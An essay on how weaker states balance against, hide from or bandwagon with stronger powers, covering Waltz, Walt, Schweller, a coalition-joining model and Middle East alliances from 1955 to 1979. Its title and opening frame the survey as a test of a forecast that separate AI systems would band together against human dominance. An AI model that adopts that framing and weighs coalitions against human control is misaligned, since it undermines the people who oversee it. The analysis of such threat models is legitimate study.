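# How often weaker states balance, hide or bandwagon, and what this implies for AI systems facing human dominance

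## The claim that states balance, and the alternatives

Balance-of-power theories in international relations hold that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others tend to check it by allying with one another or arming themselves. Diplomatic historians, notably Paul Schroeder, have answered that weaker states more often kept out of the way, looked for a protector or joined the stronger side. The balancing claim also underlies a forecast that separate AI systems, each with its own aims, would band together against human dominance, much as states supposedly do against a dominant state, or hegemon. How much the analogy supports this forecast depends on how often weaker states have actually combined against stronger ones.

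### Anarchy and Waltz's argument

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority stands above states, as a government stands above its citizens, to settle their quarrels and enforce the settlement. It does not mean disorder. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this condition, accepted that treaties and courts exist but argued that a strong state can disregard them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he cites the United States, which mined Nicaraguan waters and then denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, though it had accepted that jurisdiction before. A weaker state in Nicaragua's position has no higher authority to protect it. Nor can it rely on good relations, since without such an authority it cannot be sure that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy".

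Waltz derived balancing from anarchy in a few steps, which Quinn (2018) sets out in *Realisms*. Whatever else a state wants, it must first survive as an independent state. Under anarchy it has to secure its own survival, a condition Waltz called self-help. A state or coalition that gains far more power than the others could one day end their independence, whatever its present intentions. The others therefore have a reason to stop it from gaining that much power.

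Waltz argued that a state would join the stronger of two coalitions if it wanted power above all, but the weaker one if it put its safety first, because a victory for the stronger coalition would leave its junior members with a partner nobody could restrain. His conclusion that states balance depends on the premise that they put safety first, which Schweller (1994) disputes in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Satisfied states may well care most about keeping their position, he argues, but others want territory or standing they lack and will take risks to get it, so they have no reason to avoid the stronger side.

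Not every ruler reasons as Waltz described, but his theory does not require it. He drew on market economics, in which firms that ignore their costs tend to fail whatever their owners believe. States that persistently neglect their survival lose their independence and drop out of the system (selection). States that make lesser mistakes suffer for them, and over time they either correct course or fall behind those that chose better (socialisation). Quinn remarks in passing that states are relatively rarely destroyed outright. If so, the theory has to rely mostly on socialisation, and learning from painful experience is slow and uncertain.

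The resulting prediction is about how states behave in the aggregate and over the long run, not what Belgium or Bavaria will do in a given crisis. The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman made this point against Schroeder in an exchange of letters, *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They gave two reasons why Waltz would expect some states to fail to balance. First, where there are several great powers, governments misjudge who threatens whom or leave the balancing to one another. Second, domestic politics can keep a government from balancing even when it sees the danger. The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, for example, said that if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935, his party would have lost the next election.

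These allowances make the theory hard to refute, because one state's failure to balance proves nothing against it. The Elmans concede that Waltz never specified how common balancing should be, but they read him as expecting states to tend towards it on the whole, and they accept that evidence of states rarely balancing is a problem for him. The dispute is therefore about how often states balance, which nobody can measure without first deciding what to count.

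### What a threatened state can do

*Balancing* means opposing a stronger or more threatening power. A state balances externally when it allies with others, as the European powers did in successive coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. It balances internally when it builds up its own strength, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War arms race. Quinn reports that Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato defend Waltz on the basis of internal balancing, arguing that great powers distrust alliances but regularly arm against their rivals and copy their military innovations. This defence does not carry over easily to weaker states, because it concerns great powers, meaning states that can fight any other on roughly equal terms.

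Scholars also disagree about what states balance against. Waltz argued that they balance against power, while Stephen Walt argued in his balance-of-threat theory that they balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest.

*Bandwagoning* means joining the stronger or more threatening side, for safety or for gain. Italy did so in June 1940, when it declared war on France after Germany had nearly defeated it. Scholars define the term differently. Waltz meant joining the stronger coalition, while Walt, to fit his own theory, meant aligning with the source of danger. Schweller objects that Walt's definition comes close to capitulation and leaves out unthreatened states that join for the spoils. Italy illustrates the second objection. Walt himself mentions Mussolini's declaration of war as an example of bandwagoning for spoils, but protection from Germany was not Mussolini's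 main reason for it, so a study that looks only at how states respond to threats would leave out his decision.

*Hiding* is Schroeder's term for avoiding a threat through neutrality, isolation or withdrawal. It does not mean concealing one's abilities or aims. Britain largely stayed out of continental European alignments in the second half of the nineteenth century, and its island position, navy and wealth let it do so without grave risk. Britain is an unusual example, because hiding is more typical of the weakest states.

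*Transcending*, another of Schroeder's terms, means trying to remove a threat through shared rules, law or institutions. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states could not stop Prussia or Austria by force, so they appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own. Another historian might call this balancing, because a union of small states against two large ones looks much like an alliance.

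*Shelter* is protection that a small state gets from a larger state or an organisation in return for some of its freedom of action. Iceland, which has no army, agreed in 1951 to let the United States defend it and station troops on the island. *Hedging* means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Singapore, for example, trades heavily with China and lets American warships use its naval base.

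*Buck-passing* means leaving others to oppose a threat. A common example is Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939, which left Britain and France to face Germany without him. But Schweller asks whether the Soviet Union was passing the buck or bandwagoning to turn an attack elsewhere, and whether the two aims were the same. A study that counts such decisions needs a rule for assigning each one to a category, called its coding, and here the coding changes the result. The pact counts against Waltz's theory if it was bandwagoning, but if it was buck-passing, it is one of the failures to balance that the theory predicts when there are several great powers.

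Any of these responses can be a sensible way for a state to pursue its own interests. Schroeder more or less equated self-help with balancing, so he counted every state that hid or bandwagoned as evidence against realism, Waltz's school of thought. The Elmans reply, persuasively on this point, that a state that hides is still looking after itself. They add that other realists never expected much balancing. Robert Gilpin thought that a hegemon could go unchallenged for long periods because lesser states judge that any challenge would fail. Anarchy and self-interest alone therefore do not determine what a weaker state will do. To balance, it must also believe that opposing the stronger power has some chance of working.

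### Balancing is not the same as a balance

The phrase "balance of power" covers two claims that are easy to confuse, one about behaviour (states try to balance) and one about the outcome (no state ends up dominating the rest). *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) distinguishes theories of balancing from theories of power balances, and both from balance-of-power theory, which in Waltz's version links the outcome to the behaviour.

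Balancing behaviour and a balance of power can each occur without the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three states have strengths of 10, 4 and 3. Even if the two weaker states ally and balance as fully as Waltz's theory could require, their combined strength is only 7, and the strongest state still dominates. Now suppose instead that no state allies or arms against another, but the strongest state's economy stagnates while the middle one industrialises, until the strengths are 10, 9 and 3. Power is now fairly even between the top two states, although no state tried to make it so.

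Both patterns have real counterparts. Several coalitions formed against France after 1792 and lost, and Napoleon dominated most of the continent until 1813. For the opposite pattern, Quinn describes a line of realist thought dating back to Gilpin, which holds that a hegemon loses its position mainly because other states grow faster or gain technical capacity, and seldom because they combine to resist it.

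Jack Levy, quoted in *The Balance of Power Paradox*, suggests that a would-be hegemon may hold back from aggression because it expects a military coalition to form against it. Historians would then find no coalition to record, even though the expectation of balancing had prevented aggression. If this happens often, a count of actual alliances understates how strong the tendency to balance is. But the record would look the same if the state had never wanted to expand. To credit balancing with the restraint, a historian needs evidence that the state's leaders wanted to expand and feared a coalition.

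The two claims also need different evidence. The observation that nobody ever conquered the whole of Europe is evidence about the outcome, but by itself it is weak evidence of how weaker states chose. For that, we have to look at the choices themselves, including those of states that lost.

### Why the frequency matters to policy

If states usually balance, conquest provokes opposition, or as Waltz put it, "success leads to failure". A great power can then keep its commitments few, since threatened states elsewhere will ally on their own, and heavy-handed intervention may turn them against it. If states usually bandwagon, each victory attracts new allies and so leads to further victories, while each loss frightens existing allies into changing sides. As Schweller observes, a great power may then find it wise to fight for remote places of little value in themselves.

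Schweller also points out that scholars have traditionally believed that states balance, while the people who conduct foreign policy have tended to believe that they bandwagon. Dean Acheson warned the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, Turkey would be affected, and so would Italy, France and the whole of western Europe. The count-duke of Olivares, who directed Spanish policy in the 1630s, feared a similar chain of losses, from Milan to Naples and Sicily, and from Germany by way of Flanders to the Indies. Conquerors have counted on the same effect. Napoleon held that his power would fail unless he sustained it with new victories. But Lazare Carnot, one of France's leading strategists, worried after the country's successes of 1794 that further annexations would only weaken it and lead to an endless war.

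What statesmen feared or hoped other states would do is not evidence of what those states did, but these beliefs had consequences. Scholars have not always been consistent about bandwagoning either. Stephen Van Evera called it rare, yet he supported the American deployment to the Persian Gulf in 1990–91 because he thought that Iraq, if unchecked in Kuwait, might seize the other Gulf states, and that Syria, Jordan and their neighbours might then succumb to its power. Schweller fairly notes that this argument relies on bandwagoning logic.

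Neither picture is much help in understanding a world in which most weaker states hide. In that world, a conqueror would face no coalition at first, but few states would join it either. It could deal with its neighbours one at a time for as long as the states strong enough to stop it preferred to wait.

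## Why opposing a stronger power is hard for a weak state

States may wait for others to act even when they all want the conqueror stopped. If a coalition defeats it, the states that stayed out are as safe as those that fought, and they have kept their money and soldiers. If the coalition fails, the conqueror can punish the states that joined and leave the others alone, at least for a while. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone gains from a common effort but each gains more if the others make it. Timing makes the problem worse because a state that balances accepts a definite loss now to avoid a larger one that may never come, as Savic and Shirkey describe it in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*.

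Opposing a stronger power is harder for a weak state because its small army seldom changes the result of a war, and the state may not survive a defeat.

### A simple model of joining a coalition

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Several states face a strong power, and each decides whether to join a coalition against it without knowing what the others will do. The coalition succeeds if at least *k* states join. If it succeeds, every state gains *b*, including those that stayed out. A state that joins loses *c* whatever happens, and a further *d* if the coalition fails.

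Let *X* be the number of other states that join. If *X* is *k* or more, the coalition succeeds anyway, and a state that joins has spent *c* for nothing. If *X* is exactly *k* − 1, the state's own decision settles the matter, and joining brings it *b* − *c*. If *X* is smaller than that, the coalition fails even with its help, and the state loses *c* + *d*. Weighing each case by its probability, a state gains by joining only if

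*b* · P(*X* = *k* − 1) > *c* + *d* · P(*X* < *k* − 1)

A state's incentive to oppose a hegemon depends on the value of success, *b*, multiplied by the chance that its own contribution will be decisive. A more dangerous hegemon makes *b* larger, but this adds little to the incentive if the state expects its contribution to make no difference.

Suppose there are five states, and at least three must join a coalition for it to succeed (*k* = 3). Success is worth 10 to each state, whether or not it joined (*b* = 10). A state that joins loses 1 (*c* = 1), and loses 5 more if the coalition fails (*d* = 5). If each of the other four joins with probability 0.5, the chance that exactly two join, so that one more state would bring success, is 0.375. The chance that fewer than two join is about 0.31. Joining then gains a state 3.75 − 1 − 1.56, or about 1.2, on average. If each of the others joins with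 probability 0.3 instead, the two chances are about 0.26 and 0.65, and joining loses a state about 1.6 on average. The strong power is just as dangerous and the states are just as strong in both cases, so the difference comes only from what each state expects the others to do.

Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If all five states expect nobody to join, nobody does, because a lone opponent would lose 6. But if three of them count on one another to join, each gains 9 by doing so, because the coalition would fail without it. The other two stay out, because they would lose 1 by joining and change nothing. The same five states can therefore end up dominated or free, and knowing only their strength and interests is not enough to predict which.

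Suppose the strong power offers a payment *s* to any state that takes its side, and a victorious coalition imposes a penalty *f* on any state that did so. For simplicity, assume that one state changing sides does not alter the number needed to win. Bandwagoning then beats staying out if *s* is greater than *f* · P(*X* ≥ *k*), and it is the best choice if it also beats balancing. The table shows gains relative to staying out for *s* = 1 and *f* = 5.

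| Chance that each other state joins | Gain from balancing | Gain from bandwagoning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.6 | +0.6 | Bandwagon |
| 0.5 | +1.2 | −0.6 | Balance |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −3.7 | Stay out |

The strong power can win over a state with a payment of 1 if that state expects the coalition to fail. It would have to offer more than 9 to draw away one of three states that already count on one another. Preventing a coalition is much cheaper than breaking one up, so a strong power has good reason to approach its neighbours separately and early.

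Some of what the model leaves out makes balancing easier. Real governments talk to each other, and a treaty that obliges each party to fight only if the others do would remove much of the risk of standing alone, provided the parties trust it. States are also unequal in power, and one great power may count for as much as several small ones, so that its decision settles what the rest do.

The model also omits factors that make balancing harder. It treats other states only as possible partners, but in Europe they were usually also rivals. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that balancing against a potential hegemon uses up resources a state needs against its neighbours, who may ally with the hegemon. Siding with the hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but risks helping the hegemon dominate them all. Frendem's theory is about great powers, but a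 weak state with a hostile neighbour presumably faces the same choice with fewer resources.

In *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems*, Güner models states facing a single superpower and also finds that outcomes vary. The states may balance, bandwagon or divide into opposing camps.

### When Walt expects bandwagoning

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt concluded from Middle Eastern cases that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, but he allowed for exceptions. Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists three conditions that make a state more likely to bandwagon: it is much weaker than the power it faces, it has no available allies, or war has already begun. The model helps explain all three.

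A very weak state adds little to a coalition, so joining one rarely decides the outcome but can still anger the stronger power. A state without available allies cannot expect enough others to join it. Distance can leave a state in this position even when it has friends, because their help may not arrive. Savic and Shirkey, following Walt, expect such isolation to matter more to weak states than to great powers. They add that a state is also more likely to bandwagon if it depends on the rising power for trade, investment or aid and has no substitute for it. Membership of an international organisation makes bandwagoning less likely, they argue, because it helps threatened states coordinate.

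War makes opposing a stronger power hardest when the outcome is almost decided. A weak state can then see that the same side will win whatever the weak state does, so fighting for the loser gains it nothing, and changing sides may earn it better terms. Romania abandoned Germany and joined the Allies in August 1944, when the Soviet army was already on its territory.

Walt's balance-of-threat theory treats a nearby power as more threatening than an equally strong distant one, which is a reason to balance against it. But a small state beside a great power may be so exposed that resistance looks hopeless, and it gives way instead. Finland, the usual example, took care not to offend the Soviet Union after losing two wars to it between 1939 and 1944. Nearness alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a state will resist or give way, because that also depends on its strength and its access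 to allies.

These conditions are plausible, but they could apply to many states. Most states are weak, and many have had no ally able to reach them in time. If Walt's exceptions apply to most weak states, balancing could be uncommon among them even if he is right about when states bandwagon.

### When great powers pass the buck or bind themselves too tightly

Whether a weak state has allies depends largely on the great powers, which have a collective-action problem of their own. Waltz described two opposite ways in which several great powers can mishandle it. They may pass the buck, each leaving the others to oppose the threat. Or they may tie themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless government draws the rest into war, because none can risk its ally's defeat. Political scientists call this second failure chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together.

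Waltz's theory allows for both errors but doesn't predict which will occur. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) proposes that the answer depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If they think conquest is quick and easy, they expect an ally under attack to collapse unless they help at once and with everything they have. If they think defence is easier, they expect the ally to hold out by itself and the attacker to exhaust itself, so waiting seems safe and even beneficial.

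Christensen and Snyder's best evidence is Russia before the First World War. In 1910 the Russian general staff expected Germany to strike eastward first if war broke out over the Balkans, yet it resisted a tighter commitment to France. A few years later it expected Germany to attack France first. Russia then became more willing to help France, because its planners feared that France might fall within weeks and leave them to face Germany alone. A state that balances only when it is the next target would have become less willing. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel and its fleet, committed far less at first, as Christensen and Snyder would predict.

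By the late 1930s the memory of the trenches had persuaded most leaders that defence was stronger than attack. Stalin said in March 1939 that the democracies were stronger than Germany, and he expected them to hold out for a long time. According to Khrushchev, Stalin reacted to the fall of France in 1940 by asking, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" His surprise supports the view that his pact with Hitler was buck-passing, since it suggests that he wanted a long war in the west to wear both sides down. He may also have wanted the territory the pact gave him.

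Buck-passing left France facing a stronger Germany. In September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to conquer Czechoslovakia, which had thirty-four divisions and frontier fortifications. He would have had only eight divisions left in the west, where France would have outnumbered him seven to one. Britain offered no help, so France did not fight. France went to war a year later, after joining Britain in guaranteeing Poland. By then Germany had thirty-five divisions available in the west and had increased its frontier bunkers from 517 to 11,283.

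But French beliefs about defence may not have caused French policy. In 1938 General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, warned French politicians that an attack on the German fortifications would be slow and bloody, yet he assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the French partly adjusted their estimates to suit a policy they already preferred, but maintain that the estimates also rested on a real belief. With only two wars to compare, and nearly the same powers in both, it is hard to separate the effect of that belief from everything else that had changed since 1914.

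Savic and Shirkey give a different account of the same years. In their model, states are more tempted to delay balancing than to leave it to others, and they argue that Britain and France delayed. Both hoped that rearmament would let them confront Germany more successfully in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. A state can easily have both motives, and France seems to have had both. The remedies differ, because a government that is leaving balancing to its partners needs to learn that they cannot manage without it, whereas one that is delaying needs to learn that time favours the enemy.

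A weak state can be willing to balance against a stronger one and still have the great powers decide the outcome for it. Czechoslovakia had a capable army, a large arms industry and an alliance with France, but nobody came to its aid when Germany took its border regions in 1938 and occupied the Czech lands the following March.

### Bargaining, and Powell's model of alignment

A weak state can also try to settle with the stronger one. *In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) considers such bargaining as a third response, besides internal and external balancing. Bargaining is attractive because arming and fighting use up resources on both sides, so both would do better to agree at the outset on the result they expect.

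A stronger state may break its promises once it has grown stronger still. Savic and Shirkey argue that all balancing results from this commitment problem. They give the example of the South China Sea, where south-east Asian countries would have little reason to balance against China, and much to gain from trading with it, if it could irrevocably renounce its territorial claims. But China could revive those claims later, whatever it promised. If Savic and Shirkey are right, power alone does not provoke balancing. A strong state would face little opposition if others could trust it to leave them alone. Conceding to a state they cannot trust may only make its next demand harder to refuse.

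Savic and Shirkey find that uncertainty about a rising power's capabilities is a worse problem for a weak state than uncertainty about its intentions, which scholars often stress. They reason that a state that knows how strong its opponent is can at least work out how much force it would need if the opponent proved hostile.

Powell's model of alignment has three states. When one attacks another, the third can join the attacker, join the victim, or wait. Waltz stressed the danger of winning alongside a partner too strong to restrain, and Powell weighs this against the danger of losing. A state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win than if it joined the weaker side, but it can expect a smaller share of the gains because it is in a weaker position when the winners divide them.

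In another invented example, the two considerations balance exactly. Suppose the attacker has a strength of 5, the victim 3 and the third state 2, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The winners also divide the gains in proportion to their strength. If the third state joins the attacker, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning two-sevenths of the gains. If it joins the victim, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning two-fifths. Its expected share is one-fifth either way, so its choice must depend on something other than the desire for security or gain.

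In Powell's model, whether a state balances depends on how power is distributed, how much states lose by fighting, and how much two armies gain by fighting together. He finds no general tendency to balance. The model uses three states and assumed values, so it can't show how often real states balanced. But it does undermine the argument that states must tend to balance because they live under anarchy and want to survive. The claim that they do therefore depends more on historical evidence.

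### Whether weak states do bandwagon

These difficulties might suggest that weak states will mostly give in. In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) notes that scholars had offered many explanations of why weak states join powers that threaten the existing order, but had not tested many of them empirically. In Carter's reading, the early literature seems to imply that weak states are more likely than great powers to bandwagon.

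Most scholars also assumed that a small state's surroundings explain its foreign policy, since it has little room for error. Elman (1995), in *The Foreign Policies of Small States*, disputes this. She accepts that outside threats influence the institutions a new state adopts, but argues that those institutions then shape its military strategy. Two equally weak states facing similar dangers might therefore choose different strategies, and a model that treats them as interchangeable would not explain why.

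Eric Labs argued in *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992) that weak states mostly do not join the power that threatens them. He ranked bandwagoning low among a small state's options, as something it does when it has no better way to protect itself. His argument contradicts the common expectation about weak states but conflicts less with Walt's conditions, because Walt also expected a weak state to resist more readily when it could find an ally. Labs studied a small number of cases closely, which is enough to show that weak states can resist but too few to establish how often they did.

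## Walt's evidence from Middle East alliances, 1955–1979

Walt bases his view that balancing predominates on much broader evidence than Labs's few cases. In *The Origins of Alliances*, he studied Middle East alliances from 1955 to 1979. Even Schweller, who rejects Walt's definition of bandwagoning, conceded in 1994 that no critic had surveyed the region's alliances as extensively.

Walt had American policy in mind. In the book's *Introduction*, he shows that fears like Acheson's, which he thought exaggerated, persisted in Washington through the Cold War. In 1953 the National Security Council expected doubtful allies to be tempted by neutrality, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk later defended the Vietnam War as a way to keep America's promises believable.

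### What makes a state threatening

In Walt's balance-of-threat theory, the danger that a state poses to others has four sources:

- Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces.
- Geographic proximity matters because a state can attack its neighbours more easily than it can attack distant countries.
- Offensive capability is the ability to seize territory or bring down a government, which a large army built for defence may lack.
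- Perceived intentions are what other governments think the state means to do with its strength.

Schweller describes the level of threat as the product of these four components, but nobody can literally multiply them. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, admitted that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but added that so is a balance of power.

Walt introduced balance-of-threat theory to explain coalitions that were far larger than a balance of power required. At the start of the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States joined and Russia left, the coalition's share rose to 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, combined American, British and Soviet military spending was about 4.5 times Germany's. If states opposed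 only the strongest side, some of these countries would probably have stayed out or changed sides. Walt argues that they feared Germany because it was aggressive, even though it was weaker than all of them together.

The world wars support Walt less clearly than these ratios suggest. In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so the size of the coalition against it partly reflects its own decisions. The early Cold War is a better example for Walt. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet most of western Europe allied with the United States. The Soviet Union was closer, and west European governments trusted its intentions less.

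Stuenkel (2013), in *Book review*, sees Walt's attention to perceptions as a criticism of earlier realists, who explained alliances mainly by material strength. He still counts Walt as a realist. Including perceptions makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. A historian who infers from an alliance that its members felt threatened has assumed what the theory is supposed to show, so evidence of fear has to come from elsewhere, such as what leaders said or did before the alliance formed.

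### How Walt classified the alliances

In a review of Walt's *The Origins of Alliances*, Slantchev (2001) reports that Walt counted as an alliance any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states. Two chapters of the book cover the history, the first from the Baghdad Pact to the Six Day War in 1967 and the second up to 1979, and an appendix lists the alliances. The explanations Walt tested against this history included responses to threats, shared ideology, foreign aid and what he called penetration, meaning one state's manipulation of another's domestic politics through lobbying, propaganda or officials with divided loyalties.

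To classify a decision, Walt had to identify the state that most threatened the government making it, then see whether that government allied against the threatening state (balancing) or with it (bandwagoning). Members of the same alliance could therefore fall into different categories. In 1955–56, Syria and Saudi Arabia joined Egypt because they feared a rival bloc led by Iraq, while Jordan joined because it feared Egypt.

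The main alignments in Slantchev's summary of the book give an idea of the material.

| Years | States that aligned | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, joined by Jordan under pressure | Iraq and the Baghdad Pact |
| 1957 | Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Iraq | Egypt |
| 1958 | Jordan and Iraq | The union of Egypt and Syria |
| 1967 | Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq | Israel |
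| 1973 | Egypt and Syria, with Jordanian and Saudi support | Israel |
| 1977–79 | Syria, Libya, South Yemen, Algeria and the Palestine Liberation Organization, later joined by Jordan and Saudi Arabia | Egypt's peace with Israel |

The study's design favours a finding of balancing. Schweller points out that every state Walt examined, here and in his later work on Southwest Asia, faced a serious external threat throughout the period. He compares this to studying people in a burning house, a metaphor from Arnold Wolfers. Nearly everyone runs for the exit, so their behaviour is little guide to what they would do without a fire. A harder test would look for states that balanced against an aggressor before it threatened them directly.

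The other feature is that Walt studied alliances. *Literature Review* (2011), a blog post on Walt's work, finds his result unsurprising for this reason. A threat arises when one state wants to change something that another wants to keep, but allies have to agree about something. A state will therefore usually have little in common with the state that threatens it most, and will seldom ally with it. A government that makes quiet concessions, or stays neutral and hopes to be left alone, may never appear in a list of alliances. Walt's finding is strong evidence that threatened states in the region seldom allied with the source of the threat, but much weaker evidence that they usually resisted.

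### The Arab monarchies turn against Nasser

Egypt's 1957 alliance with Syria and Saudi Arabia is one of the clearest cases of balancing in the period. Two years earlier, Iraq had joined the Baghdad Pact, a treaty network with Turkey, Pakistan, Iran and Britain, and was using it to seek leadership of the Arab world. Egypt's ruler, Gamal Abdel Nasser, organised the opposition. Syria and Saudi Arabia sided with him because they feared the pact and because Western influence was unpopular at home. Egypt and Syria also broke the Western monopoly on aid to the region by turning to the Soviet Union.

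Nasser soon lost these allies because of his success. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 and had to withdraw, he was the most admired leader in the Arab world, and his neighbours began to fear him more than they feared Iraq. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with him and formed an alliance with Iraq, encouraged by the Eisenhower Doctrine, an American promise of help to Middle Eastern states that resisted communism. The Saudi king was now allied with the Hashemites, the family that ruled Iraq and Jordan, even though his own family had driven them out of western Arabia in the 1920s.

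Egypt's army had just lost the Sinai to Israel, so a sudden growth in military power can't explain why the kings changed sides. Nasser's prestige and apparent aims explain it better, as Walt's theory would predict. Kings aligned against Nasser again the next year, when Jordan and Iraq formed a federation in response to Egypt and Syria's merger into the United Arab Republic. By 1962 Nasser's attacks on conservative governments had left Egypt isolated. The Egypt volume of Country Studies, a series of reference handbooks, describes how other Arab governments worked against his attempt to direct their foreign policy, and how his intervention in Yemen's civil war drained Egypt's resources.

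### Egypt, Syria and the war of 1973

The Arab alliance against Israel in 1973 was also a case of balancing, but it took a long time to form. Seven members of the Arab League had signed a joint defence treaty in June 1950. According to Kuo's *Following the Leader*, the treaty never turned their armies into an effective combined force. Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq formed a coalition in 1967, but Israel routed their armies in six days.

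That defeat gave the Arab states strong reasons to cooperate, but at first they cooperated badly. While Egypt fought Israel along the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970, the other Arab states left most of the fighting to it. A joint command meant to threaten Israel from the east collapsed in 1970 because Iraq and Syria were hostile to each other.

Cooperation became easier after Nasser died that year. His successor, Anwar Sadat, abandoned Nasser's attempt to dominate the Arab world, so other governments could help Egypt without strengthening a state that might later turn on them. Egypt and Syria agreed on limited war aims. Jordan promised to enter the war once Syria had retaken the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and Saudi Arabia hinted that it would use its oil exports as a weapon. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973 and made gains for several days before Israel recovered.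 Slantchev calls this coalition the first effective Arab alliance against Israel.

Walt can fairly count the alliance as balancing, but the delay in forming it is as informative as the result. For most of the period, the states facing Israel spent much of their effort opposing one another. The danger from Israel was plain by June 1967, yet they could not form an effective coalition until the strongest of them stopped frightening the rest.

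### Jordan gives in to Egypt

Walt counted Jordan's behavior in 1955–56 as a case of bandwagoning. Britain wanted Jordan to join the Baghdad Pact, and King Hussein's government was inclined to agree. Nasser's broadcasts appealed directly to his admirers in Jordan, and riots broke out in December 1955. Hussein stayed out of the pact, dismissed the British commander of his army and, in October 1956, joined a military command with Egypt and Syria.

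Jordan was weak and King Hussein could not count on the support of his own population, so he gave in to the state that threatened his throne. He changed sides in 1957, when American support became available. Walt concluded that states bandwagon in the hope that the threatening power will moderate its aims. Hussein's quick reversal suggests that he had little such hope, or soon lost it.

Jamie Allinson explains Jordan's decision differently. According to Johnson's paper comparing realist and constructivist accounts of the region, Allinson argues that Jordan stayed out of the pact because of social conflicts that the uneven spread of capitalism had created inside the country. His explanation is partly compatible with Walt's, since Nasser put pressure on King Hussein through discontented Jordanians. But if Allinson is right, Hussein was giving way to his own subjects more than to Egypt.

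In late May 1967 Hussein again placed his forces under Egyptian command, after Egyptian propaganda had attacked him for a long time. This could be balancing against Israel or bandwagoning with Egypt, depending on which he feared more, and he had good reason to fear both.

### Balancing against neighbours, with outside help

According to Slantchev, Walt found that the two superpowers chose regional partners to balance each other, while the region's states cared little about the global balance and allied in response to threats from their neighbours. Egypt wanted Soviet weapons to use against Israel and rival Arab states, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia wanted American protection from Egypt.

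Walt described the region as having several powers in a world divided between two superpowers. *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), a review essay on his book, notes that this led Middle Eastern governments to prefer superpower support to alliances with one another. A local partner had few resources to spare and might become a rival. The Soviet Union and the United States could send weapons and money from a distance, and each was eager to keep the other out.

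This competition also meant that clients had to concede fairly little in return for protection. Walt found that aid gave the superpowers surprisingly little control over their clients. A dissatisfied client could turn to the other superpower. The client also usually cared more about the issue in dispute than its patron did, so it bargained harder. Aid could even weaken a patron's influence by making the client strong enough to ignore its advice.

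These conditions limit what we can infer from the survey about weak states facing a dominant power. Egypt was the nearest thing to a would-be Arab hegemon, but it could not conquer its neighbours one after another, and most of its opponents could call on a superpower far stronger than Egypt. The survey shows that weak states often oppose a dangerous neighbour when a powerful outsider supports them, but a state facing a hegemon with no rival has no such outsider. Jordan, which gave in, was the closest to that position in Walt's material before 1957.

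The results here also depend on how alliances are classified. A government that sided with the United States was joining the strongest state in the world, which looks like bandwagoning on Waltz's definition. Walt could count it as balancing because the government feared Egypt or the Soviet Union.

### Southwest Asia

In his 1988 article, Walt extended the study to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran and Turkey both bordered the Soviet Union, so they were a more direct test of whether a weak state resists a superpower next door.

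Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the Second World War and were still there in 1946 after British and American forces had left. Separatists had declared republics in Iran's Azerbaijan and Kurdish regions. Ahmad Qavam, the prime minister, rejected a one-sided Soviet offer of partial withdrawal and then tried conciliation. He agreed to an oil concession, but only if Soviet troops withdrew fully and parliament approved it, which parliament was likely to refuse and later did. In August he brought three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet.

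Qavam and the Shah meanwhile kept asking the American ambassador, George Allen, what help they could expect. Allen could offer little beyond advice to rely on the United Nations. In October the Shah ordered Qavam to expel the Tudeh ministers anyway. Eleven days later the United States announced a sale of military equipment, and by the end of the year the Iranian army had retaken Azerbaijan.

Walt concluded from this sequence that Iran's resistance didn't depend on a firm American promise. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. As Walt acknowledges, several historians think Allen's private encouragement in the days before the expulsion was crucial. Soviet troops had also left Iran in May, which made defiance less dangerous. A historian who looked only at the summer of 1946 would have recorded Iran as accommodating the Soviet Union.

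Turkey resisted more openly. When the Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed it to build bases there, the Turkish government said it would fight alone if necessary, though some American officials doubted this. Turkey then asked to join NATO, and after Britain and France turned it down for not being European, it sent troops to the Korean War and won admission. Walt also interpreted Turkey's late move towards the Allies in the Second World War as balancing. He argued that Turkey's real purpose was to gain British and American support against the Soviet Union, even though it appeared to be joining the winning side against Germany.

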